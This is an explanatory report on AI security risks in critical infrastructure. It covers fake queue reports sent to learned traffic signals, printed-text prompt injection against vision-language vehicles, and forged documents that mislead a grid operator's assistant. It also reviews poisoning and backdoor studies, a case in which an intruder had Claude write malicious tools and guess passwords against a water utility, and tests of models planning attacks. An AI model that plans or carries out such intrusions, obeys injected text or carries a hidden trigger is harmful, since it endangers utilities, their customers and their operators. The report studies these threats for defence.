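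With up to 10 imaginary cars per lane, the attack also cut the average wait on the attacker's approach from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A driver could use such an attack to get a green light sooner.

Saleh and colleagues tested the attack only in a simulation of one junction, and they did not test any defences. Five other controllers trained in the same way also did worse under attack, with the average wait rising from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. An attacker would have to compromise the device that reports the queue or invent several vehicle identities that the system accepts. The researchers do not claim that one authenticated car could pose as 20.

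The learned controller was faster than the fixed timetable even under attack, but a timetable is a weak baseline because many conventional signals already adjust to traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that learned control cut delay by 11 to 31 per cent compared with a well-tuned signal that adjusts to traffic. If false reports almost tripled the delay under learned control, as the smaller attack did to waiting times in Cologne, drivers would face at least twice the delay of the conventional signal. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different junctions and measures.

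Learned traffic-signal controllers can lose their advantage over rule-based ones even without an attacker. In *Active Inference for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in Noisy Nonstationary IoT Environments* (2026), a reinforcement-learning controller was tested with blocked sensors, bad weather and random disruptions at the same time. Its average idle time was 197.3 seconds, compared with 198.5 seconds for a rule-based controller. A third controller, which used a different method, averaged 156.8 seconds.

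### Written words as an attack

Some experimental vehicles and robots use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and can suggest what to do next. These models can read, so an attacker may be able to write an instruction on a board instead of calculating a pattern. Researchers have misled them in driving simulations and on small robots by placing printed words in view of the camera. This is a physical form of prompt injection, a type of attack that can also affect the software operators use.

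For attackers, lettering has an advantage over patterned stickers because people already design it to be legible from different distances and angles. A vehicle also can't ignore all text, since it has to obey words such as "road closed". The researchers chose the models they tested, so their experiments, like the early sticker tests, reveal a weakness but not how often it would affect vehicles on sale.

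### What a road authority can do

The difference between laboratory and commercial results suggests that a stickered sign will fool few of today's cars, though it may fool some of them every time. A road authority doesn't know which recognition systems are on its roads and can't update them. But it can remove stickers from stop signs quickly, treating them as a safety fault even when people can still read the sign. Inspectors should also look for unofficial signs and posters, because a car that remembers signs it has detected may need to see a fake only briefly. Both jobs matter more as drivers hand over more of the driving to their cars.

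There is no comparable test of attacks on traffic signals in use, so an authority should not assume that those attacks would fail as often as the sticker attacks did. A commercial signal controller might reject the false reports or accept them all. The authority can test this before buying, without expertise in machine learning, by reporting the longest possible queue on one approach in a simulator and measuring the waits on the others, since average waits for the whole junction could hide much of the harm.

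The authority can also install sensors that an attacker's messages can't reach. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicle messages against data from such sensors. They also recommend faster roadside computers and algorithms that cope better while many vehicles are unconnected. Twenty queued cars occupy roughly 140 metres of lane, so a camera or in-road detector could expose a fake queue of that length. An attacker who added only two or three fake cars would be harder to catch but would probably do less damage.

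Limits built into the signal hardware help with safety more than with congestion. I-SIG's hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times, but the attacks still caused delays without exceeding them. *MDRC* (2026) describes a defence that reconstructs traffic conditions after corrupted or missing sensor data has been detected. Its tests included a commercial signal controller that kept enforcing its own safety constraints.

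Switching to a fixed timetable during an attack could backfire. At the Cologne junction, the average wait was 38.9 seconds under the timetable, compared with 27.2 seconds under the larger attack, so an attacker would do more harm by triggering the switch than by going unnoticed. A conventional adaptive signal with its own road sensors would probably be a better fallback, as long as the authority keeps those sensors working after installing the learned controller.

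## What new weaknesses do language models and AI agents bring?

Text in a document can mislead the software that a control room consults, just as printed words can mislead a vehicle that reads signs. An attacker could do this by hiding an instruction in a supplier's notice that the software reads, without any access to the utility's pumps or breakers. Several utilities may also use the same language model, so one corrupted model could mislead all of them at once. The harm depends largely on how much authority operators give the software and how carefully people check its advice.

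### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Ordinary software can separate commands from data. For example, a maintenance database can receive the text of a ticket through a channel reserved for data. If the ticket contains the words "delete all records", the database stores them as text and doesn't run them as a command.

A language model has only one channel. The software around it joins the developer's instructions *s*, the operator's question *q* and any retrieved documents *d* into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token:

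P(next token | *s*, *q*, *d*)

Because the calculation uses all three parts, a sentence in a document can change the answer just as a sentence in the instructions can. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give their instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples and may not always apply it, so an attacker can look for wording that the examples did not cover.

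Filtering out instructions would not work well, because operating manuals consist largely of instructions. "Open the bypass before isolating the pump" may be good advice in a manual and an attack in a forged notice. The difference is who wrote the sentence and with what authority, which can't be determined from the wording alone. Researchers have bypassed most of the published prompt injection defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

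Some attacks need no hidden instructions. If a forged manual gives the wrong pressure limit, a model could repeat that limit even if it perfectly separated instructions from data.

### From a forged notice to a strained grid

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use their hypothetical grid scenario to show how one bad document could cause problems in several systems. To give the scenario some numbers, suppose a power line can safely carry 300 MW.

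The grid operator's assistant comes from a supplier and helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. In this example, the attacker changes a supplier's notice, which is one of the assistant's sources, so that it gives the line's limit as 400 MW.

The false figure does no harm until the grid is under stress. When a nearby line fails, an operator asks how to relieve the overload. The assistant retrieves the notice and recommends switching that would put 380 MW on the line. The advice follows the usual format and cites an approved supplier. The operator has a screen full of alerts, incomplete information and little time, and accepts the advice.

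The protection relay might disconnect the line before any damage occurs, but the 380 MW would then shift onto other lines. Thapa and colleagues also describe a more serious possibility, in which the bad advice changes the protection settings or the assumptions staff use to schedule power stations. Either change could put neighbouring systems under more stress.

The false limit can spread without further action by the attacker. A planner may schedule maintenance as though the line could carry 400 MW, and automated tools may copy the figure. If the line doesn't fail and someone records the switching as a success, the assistant could later retrieve that record as a precedent. Staff who discover the forgery have to trace every tool that used it, and may not know whether they or the supplier should withdraw the assistant.

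Prompt injection, poisoning and deception of the operator are conventional labels for parts of this scenario. Thapa and colleagues argue that such labels don't explain how the parts combine into a wider failure, so they sort the risk into five "dynamics", which the table applies to the scenario.

| Dynamic | In the example | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the attacker write a convincing notice | Test the assistant against attackers who adapt |
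| Infiltration pathways | The notice enters the document library | Check the origin and history of documents and updates |
| Cross-system propagation | Other tools reuse the false limit | Map which tools depend on which data |
| Control authority | A hurried operator accepts the advice | Restrict the assistant and keep a safe fallback |
| Response capacity | Nobody knows who should withdraw the assistant | Agree an incident plan with the supplier |

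The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later spread. Of the 226 sources the researchers reviewed, 157 dealt with what AI allows attackers and defenders to do, but only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems. They acknowledge that evidence on this is sparse, partly because such spread is hard to observe.

### How much poison does a model need?

An attacker can also corrupt a model before a utility buys it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without breaking into the developer's systems. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

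Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption on 72 models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

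The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required the same percentage as it did for the smallest model, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. A utility that fine-tunes a model on its own incident tickets therefore can't rely on good tickets to dilute a few poisoned ones.

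Gibberish would be a nuisance in a control room, but staff would notice it immediately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

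In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, would survive later training. They did not repeat the 250-document experiment. They trained agents of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned, and then gave them the usual later training on clean data.

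The backdoor survived in the largest agent. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was an unusual string in accompanying material, such as an extract from a ticket, the agent did so for 10.5 per cent. These figures overstate the risk from any single request, because an agent that issued the command in only 5 per cent of attempts would score 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent.

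The main experiment also used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the unusual string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. These documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. A similar amount of poison therefore caused gibberish reliably in Souly's experiment but a harmful action only occasionally in this one. The experiments differed in other ways too, and Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with only 2,500 documents.

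It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu's main experiment, the attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder attack, nudging models towards a preferred answer through comments in public discussions. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. These models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither trend is a reliable guide to how vulnerable the models a utility would buy are.

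Buyers would struggle to find such a backdoor with ordinary tests. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

An attacker targeting one utility may find it easier to tamper with the document library that the utility's AI assistant searches than with a model's training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which planting five documents per targeted question succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Such documents can take effect as soon as the assistant retrieves them. The attacker still has to plant them where the assistant will find them, which should be harder when staff approve every addition to the library than when the assistant searches the web.

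### One supplier, many utilities

Suppose each of ten utilities has a 1 per cent chance per year of receiving a compromised model. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that two or more receive one in the same year is about 0.4 per cent. If all ten use the same model, the chance that they are all affected is 1 per cent. The average number of affected utilities is the same in both cases, but when they share a model, an affected utility can't count on its neighbours for spare power or repair crews.

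Sharing a model also has advantages, because a large supplier can probably afford better security than ten small ones and can withdraw a bad version from every customer at once. A utility could keep a second model as a backup, but both models could contain the same backdoor if they were trained on the same public text.

Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators keep a list of each AI system's components, including its models, data sources and update channels. The tools for producing such lists are still immature. A digital signature can show who supplied a model and that nobody has changed it since, but it would not reveal a backdoor planted before the supplier signed it. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to test how a model behaves as well as check where it came from.

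The list will also be incomplete if staff use AI tools their employer has not approved, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot may give an outside company information that would help an attacker. Banning such tools may only hide their use, so the researchers recommend providing an approved alternative that keeps logs and controls access.

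### What the joint guidance recommends

December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. It warns that language models can produce plausible but false answers and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Operators could still use a model to summarise maintenance tickets, but they should not use one to decide whether the pressure in a pipe is safe.

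Where AI influences equipment directly, the agencies want to limit how much it can do without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest safety thresholds or alternative sensors to decide when a person must step in. They also want staff to know how to check the AI's output by other means, such as a voltage reading or their own senses.

The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network sends out the data an AI system needs without giving that system permanent access to the network. For example, a utility could copy pump readings to its business network through a one-way link. An assistant there could analyse the readings, but an attacker who took over the assistant could not use that link to send commands to the pumps. But the link would not stop a notice forged to look like a supplier's from reaching the assistant.

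The agencies also want operators to decide in advance how poor an AI system's output must be before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and how staff will bypass or replace the system. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the total time from when unsafe behaviour starts to when it is contained. If software flags a bad recommendation in 5 seconds, but staff need 10 minutes to confirm the problem and 20 more to find someone authorised to switch the assistant off, the plant is exposed for about half an hour.

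Contracts can make it easier to switch the AI off. CISA recommends that operators require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, say where its models run and report signs that the AI could give improper advice. Operators should also control when AI features can be turned off, because some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work.

The guidance is voluntary. It covers language models and agents, but much of its advice applies to AI systems in general. It lists prompt injection as a risk without explaining it. It also suggests that staff ask for an explanation of the AI's decisions, though the agencies say it is an open question whether the available tools are adequate for OT. In the grid scenario, an explanation could make the bad advice more convincing, because the assistant would cite the forged notice.

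Ludvigsen (2025) is more sceptical. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, he argues that language models conflict with good security practice and that companies should avoid them in some situations. He prefers symbolic AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote, although he accepts that it also has traceability problems. His criticism of AI coding tools relies partly on studies from 2022 and 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well current models write code. His preference for predictable systems is easier to defend in a plant, where engineers need to know in advance what a controller will do.

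### Why limited authority helps even when the model is fooled

An agent can do direct harm only through the actions available to it. If *A* is the set of single actions it can take and *h*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* would cause, the worst outcome from one action is:

worst harm = max *h*(*a*), for *a* in *A*

As with the water company's pressure band, an attacker who fully controls the agent can choose the worst action in *A* but can't add a new one, so engineers can reduce the possible harm by removing dangerous actions. Similarly, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever activates the backdoor.

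Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because injected text may override a developer's instruction never to open a certain breaker. The injected text cannot make the agent open the breaker if the agent's account lacks permission to do so. The table shows how the possible harm grows with the agent's authority.

| What the agent can do | Worst direct result if an attacker fools it | Remaining protection |
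|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise documents | Staff receive false advice | Their own checks |
| Draft switching orders | Staff receive a harmful order | The person who approves it |
| Adjust equipment within fixed limits | Equipment stays at the worst permitted setting | The limits, interlocks and staff |
| Issue any command | Equipment receives a dangerous command | Interlocks, relays and staff |

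Permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read network diagrams, open email from outside the organization and send replies could follow an instruction in an email to send the diagrams to a stranger. Removing any one of the three permissions would block this theft.

Some actions can be undone, which also limits harm. Staff can restore an earlier maintenance schedule in minutes, but they can't recall contaminated water that customers have already drunk. Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, which combines such limits, as the default for high-risk uses.

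### Will a tired operator approve anything?

People who work with a machine that is usually right may stop checking its output, which is called automation bias. If the bias is strong enough, requiring human approval gives little protection. Thapa and colleagues describe it as an old problem that persuasive language models make worse. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss safety information and lose their manual skills. Both concerns are plausible, but neither CISA nor Thapa's team measured how often control-room staff approve bad advice.

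However, Axelsson concluded that people don't trust systems that raise many false alarms. If trust depends on a system's record in this way, people may closely check an assistant that gives poor advice every day but hardly check a good one, even when an attacker has fooled it.

If an assistant makes 50 recommendations a day for 200 days and one of them is malicious, an operator who approves all 10,000 will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Checking each one for five minutes would take more than 800 hours and find a single attack, so even a rested and conscientious operator would have good reason to skim.

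The objection is therefore a strong argument against asking people to approve everything. A utility could let the assistant do harmless tasks alone, use software to block actions that are never acceptable, and require human approval only for actions that are both risky and sometimes necessary. If that left two decisions a day instead of 50, the operator could spend 20 minutes on each and still save more than three hours.

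A utility can measure automation bias by including unsafe recommendations in simulator exercises and counting how many the staff reject. Two independent reviewers who each reject 40 per cent would together reject 64 per cent. But two people who read the same persuasive text are not really independent, so a second source of information may help more than a second reader. In the grid scenario, a reviewer who checked the original engineering records would find that the line's limit is 300 MW and have a clear reason to reject the switching.

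## Have such attacks happened?

Intruders have shut down a town's water plant, opened a valve on a dam and locked utilities out of their own controllers, mostly by finding poorly protected equipment on the internet. At least one intruder has used commercial AI models to look for a way into a water utility's operational technology (OT). Investigators' accounts of these cases describe no attack on a learned component, such as a demand forecast or an anomaly detector. Such attacks may be rare because simpler methods still work, or they may happen but be recorded as equipment faults.

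### Ordinary intrusions

In November 2023, a screen at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked". The station used a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. Operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand, according to a personal blog post by Hammer that draws on official documents. WaterISAC (2023), which shares security information among US water utilities, connected the incident with similar attacks in several states. According to CISA (2023), a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was using default passwords to break into internet-exposed PLCs of one Israeli make. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*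 (2026), a later advisory from seven US agencies, including the FBI.

In April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve on a dam at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. Officials suspected they got in through a weak password on the dam's web-based control panel, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The dam's owner discovered the problem on 7 April and told the authorities three days later. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* reports that the valve released an extra 497 litres a second, which comes to about 7 million litres over the four hours. The riverbed could carry a far greater flow, and the dam mainly serves a fish farm. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers, according to The Washington Times (2025).

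The July 2026 attacks on Minnesota's water systems were much broader, affecting operational technology at more than 30 community systems over two days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Plymouth lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but operated them manually. Maple Plain maintained its service and declared a local state of emergency to support its response.

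The treatment plant in the town of Braham went offline. Workers noticed that the well feeding the water tower had malfunctioned, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, credited the tower with saving the town, since it typically holds about two days of drinking water.

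The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains how the attackers disrupted utilities in at least seven states that week. They connected to PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Control-room software could no longer find the controllers, and staff could not log in to restore the addresses. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The damage depended partly on whether a PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

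CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It warned that even well-run utilities could have undocumented cellular modems installed by suppliers. Contractors had also given several victims similar network set-ups, so an attacker who breached one customer could use the same method on others. This problem arose without any AI, but an AI supplier with many customers could also create it, as the previous section described.

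CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Many of the targeted systems may have kept working normally. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that spy agencies suspected Iran, but investigators also considered whether someone else was imitating Iranian hackers.

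The safeguards that limited the harm in Minnesota did not depend on recognising the attack. A full water tower gives staff time to respond whether a pump stops because of a hacker, a worn bearing or an adversarial input to an AI model. Manual operation also works in each case, provided that staff still know how to do it.

### Intrusions that used AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos, which sells OT security, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

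The intruder showed no real knowledge of OT. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, they told Claude, Anthropic's language model, to gather information about it. Claude found a server that passed data between the OT and office networks and identified it as a valuable target, although the intruder had told it nothing about industrial systems. The server's login page required only a password. Claude researched the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran an automated guessing attack. None of the guesses worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the OT network.

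AI mainly saved the intruder time. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between computers, and revised it when something failed. Claude also turned a basic program for controlling compromised machines into a finished one within two days. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours, but Dragos found no new method of attacking industrial equipment.

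Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities should also monitor their OT networks. The case only partly supports this, because preventive security kept the intruder out of the OT network. The evidence on speed is more persuasive. If an intruder can find the link to OT within hours of entering an office network, a utility that reviews its alarms once a week will probably be too late.

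The OECD's incident monitor also lists the case, in the machine-written entry *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The attacker used AI as a tool, and the utility may not have used any itself. Anyone counting "AI incidents" to estimate how often attackers fool a utility's models would therefore have to exclude this one.

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers searched for internet-exposed devices with outdated software or weak protection. Their scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring targets, testing their tools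 and preparing for later disruption. They listed equipment damage among the possible consequences but reported no sabotage.

The agencies believe that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed for such work. They give no measurement of either, and they do not explain how they established that AI wrote the scripts. Their advice is sound either way, because the scripts exploit known flaws and poor passwords. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, which could get them past a rule that looks for known malware. But an allowlist of approved engineering computers would still block a script running on any other computer.

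### What tests of AI attack planning show

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best foreign model with openly available parameters managed 36.2 per cent, and the best American one 5.2 per cent. The headline's 90 per cent therefore applies only to the three strongest models.

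Frenos ran 16,980 tests: 13,884 that required a single decision, 2,520 that required a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The models worked from information the researchers supplied, and none attacked a real plant. They sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos says the study does not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The company sells security to the kind of operator that its results would worry. It did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

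A plan that looks workable can still fail in practice. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working on a real network, the whole attack will succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. The Mexican intruder's plan was reasonable, but it failed at a login page. However, automated attackers can try many targets with little effort, so a success rate that would discourage a person may be high enough for them.

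The gap between commercial and open models may exist because the commercial ones are better at planning, although *Yeni Şafak* presents it as a sign of gaps in security safeguards. It matters for defence because suppliers of commercial models can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Hammer points out, whereas nobody can do so for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The Mexican case suggests that this advantage has limits, because the intruder built a full set of tools using two suppliers' models.

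### Attacks on a learned component

Feeding false temperatures to a demand forecast or poisoning a detector's training data would count as an attack on a learned component. The US agencies' advisories and Dragos's account describe no such attacks. They also don't specify whether the affected plants used learned components, so they are better evidence of how intruders got in than of what happened to any models the plants used.

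The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques and case studies of attacks on AI. Either may include cases that the agencies and Dragos had no reason to discuss.

Some ordinary intrusions come close to being adversarial attacks on AI. In the campaign that the FBI and its partners described in 2026, attackers manipulated the data on operators' screens. If they had also changed the readings that a model used, they would have given it false inputs, but the advisory does not mention any model. In the July attacks, a controller with a new network address would have stopped sending readings to any software that relied on it. A forecasting model could have failed, but only because its data was missing, as a spreadsheet would.

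Outside infrastructure, attackers already evade machine-learning components. Vassilev and colleagues described phishing pages that did this with only simple image edits, which weakens the argument that such attacks are too difficult for ordinary criminals.

### Are these attacks rare because simpler ones work?

Makers of phishing pages have to fool the detector because it stands between them and their victims. An intruder who can log in to a water plant's PLC has no such detector to get past and can stop a pump directly. Falsifying a demand forecast would be a slower and less certain way to interrupt supply. The July attackers caused disruption by changing a few settings on each controller, whereas the attackers in Chen and colleagues' grid simulations had to falsify weather data hour by hour.

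Attackers may also find few AI systems worth targeting. Because AI seldom controls equipment directly, an attacker who fools a model usually still needs a person to follow its advice. Attackers also need to know that a model exists and roughly how it works, whereas they can find exposed PLCs in minutes with a search service.

This explanation fits every intrusion described above, but it applies better to opportunists than to patient, well-funded groups. An attacker who wants publicity will prefer a message on a screen, while one who wants a blackout to look like an accident may prefer to alter a forecast, even if that takes months to prepare. Hammer cites US agencies as saying that, by February 2024, Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Groups that patient would have time to study a utility's models.

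### Or do staff record them as faults?

Even fairly crude tampering can go unnoticed. At one US site that the FBI examined, attackers left a controller's normal program in place but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The campaign's changes also disabled alarms and shutdown functions, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. Malicious code from the 2023 campaign was still turning up on devices in July 2026. In Braham, workers first noticed the problem, not an automated alert.

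Engineers can find this kind of tampering by comparing a controller's program with a clean copy. At least one organisation hit in July discovered altered programs after noticing discrepancies across several sites. The same check would detect a replaced model, but not an evasion attack, which leaves the model's file unchanged. If the false data came from an outside weather service, the utility's logs would show only its usual connection to that service. Staff would see a bad forecast but might not suspect an attack, because every utility has bad forecasts.

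Better software may not help much with diagnosing such attacks. *HydroJEV*'s screening tool failed to recognise at least three-quarters of the simulated pump attacks that hid their own traces. An engineer who finds a broken pump and no sign of an intruder will reasonably conclude that the equipment failed on its own.

How much the silence tells us depends on how often someone would recognise an attack and publish it. If *N* attacks have happened and each has a chance *r* of reaching the public record, independently of the others, the chance that none has appeared is:

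P(no recorded case) = (1 − *r*)ᴺ

| Attacks that happened | *r* = 1% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

If half of all attacks became public, an empty record would be strong evidence that fewer than five had happened. If only one in a hundred did, the record could easily stay empty after 20 attacks. The advisories give no estimate of *r*, the share of attacks that become public, for attacks on learned components. It is probably lower than for the July intrusions, which locked staff out of their own equipment.

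At present, the better-supported explanation is that such attacks are rare. Investigators have repeatedly found simple ways in, and attackers have little reason to abandon methods that work. The idea that staff mistake attacks for faults rests on what could happen and on evidence from other kinds of tampering. Both explanations could be true, since a small number of attacks would be especially easy to overlook.

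### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Utilities would need to keep better records of each model's inputs, outputs and version. Engineers could then check the input behind a bad forecast against an independent source. A temperature reading that differs from those of several nearby stations would suggest tampering or a broken sensor. If the input was correct, running it through a trusted earlier copy of the model could show whether someone had altered the current one, but it would not expose a backdoor present in both copies.

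With such records, investigators could examine a random sample of unexplained faults. Suppose they checked 300 and found no attacks. If 1 per cent of unexplained faults were attacks, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the true share would probably be below 1 per cent. This works only if the investigators would recognise an attack when they examined one. Mandatory incident reports are a less suitable sample, because an attack that resembles a minor fault may fall below the legal threshold for reporting.

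Utilities could also stage attacks to estimate how often staff recognise them. A power company could run a copy of its forecasting model alongside the real one, alter the copy's temperature data without telling the staff who review it, and count how often they suspect tampering. If they suspected it in 3 of 20 trials, that would suggest a recognition rate of about 15 per cent for that kind of attack, though so few trials would give only a rough figure. The share of attacks that became public would be lower still, since utilities may not disclose every attack they recognise.

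The two explanations also lead to different predictions about well-protected utilities. If attackers ignore learned components because exposed PLCs are easier to attack, attacks on models should become more common as utilities take those PLCs offline and give models more authority, starting with utilities that have done both. If staff have been mistaking attacks for faults, better records should reveal cases even at utilities whose defences and use of AI have not changed, including cases from before anyone looked for them.

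## How do styles of regulation deal with an attack nobody foresaw?

Lawmakers have to write security rules before anyone knows which attacks on learned components will matter most. They can list the measures an operator must take, set a result the operator must achieve, require the operator to plan, or only give advice. A list of measures can miss a new attack, much as a detection rule based on known attack signatures does. But a law can also require safeguards that no detector provides, such as staff who know how to close a valve by hand.

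### Four styles, one pipeline

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, applies when the company acts and specifies the equipment or steps it must use. An outcome-based, or performance-based, rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule applies to planning. The company must assess its own risks and write a plan, and usually has to show that it follows the plan. Voluntary guidance may recommend any of these things, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

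US rules on the physical safety of pipelines include an example of each binding style, as Dempsey (2022) explains in *Cybersecurity Regulation*. Steel pipes corrode in much the same way everywhere, so the regulator prescribes cathodic protection, usually a low-voltage current that prevents rust. The pressure a pipe can hold without bursting depends on the steel and the thickness of the wall, so the regulator gives a formula for the maximum pressure and lets designers choose the materials. The risk of a plough or digger hitting a pipe varies from field to field, so each operator has to write its own damage-prevention programme. Pipeline companies had only voluntary guidelines for cybersecurity until 2021.

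Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescriptive rules suit similar companies whose technology changes slowly, and that outcome-based rules suit results the government can measure cheaply. They argue that management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds. Neither seems to hold for attacks on learned components, because utilities use different models, suppliers update them, and a successful attack may look like a fault.

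### When a new attack appears

Suppose a gas pipeline company uses machine learning to detect leaks from pressure and flow readings. A researcher finds that false readings can hide a leak if they drift slowly enough, and no law or company plan mentions this kind of attack. The table shows what would probably happen under each style of regulation.

| Style | Who must notice | Who may change the defence | Likely delay | Who is accountable |
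|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The regulator | The operator may add measures, but only the regulator can require them | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years | The operator, for omitting a listed measure |
| Outcome-based | The operator | The operator | As long as the operator needs | The operator, if the result falls short |
| Management-based | The operator, when it reviews its risks | The operator, sometimes with approval | Days, or until the next review | The operator, for a poor plan or for ignoring it |
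| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | The operator | Weeks for new advice, but operators may never follow it | Nobody |

Under a prescriptive rule, a company that has reset its passwords and installed its patches has complied, even if it knows about the drifting readings. To require a new defence, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, publish the final rule and then wait 30 days before it takes effect. Emergency powers are much faster. In May 2021, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut its 5,500-mile system for nearly a week, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had a first directive in force before the end of the month. Unlike the Colonial attack, though, a hidden leak might not alarm anybody.

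An outcome-based rule might forbid any large leak from going undetected for more than an hour. The company would be responsible however the attacker caused the failure, and could change its detector the same day. But the regulator would usually discover a poor defence only after it failed. A company with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A company with twice the risk still has a 66 per cent chance, so a clean record does little to show which company is safer.

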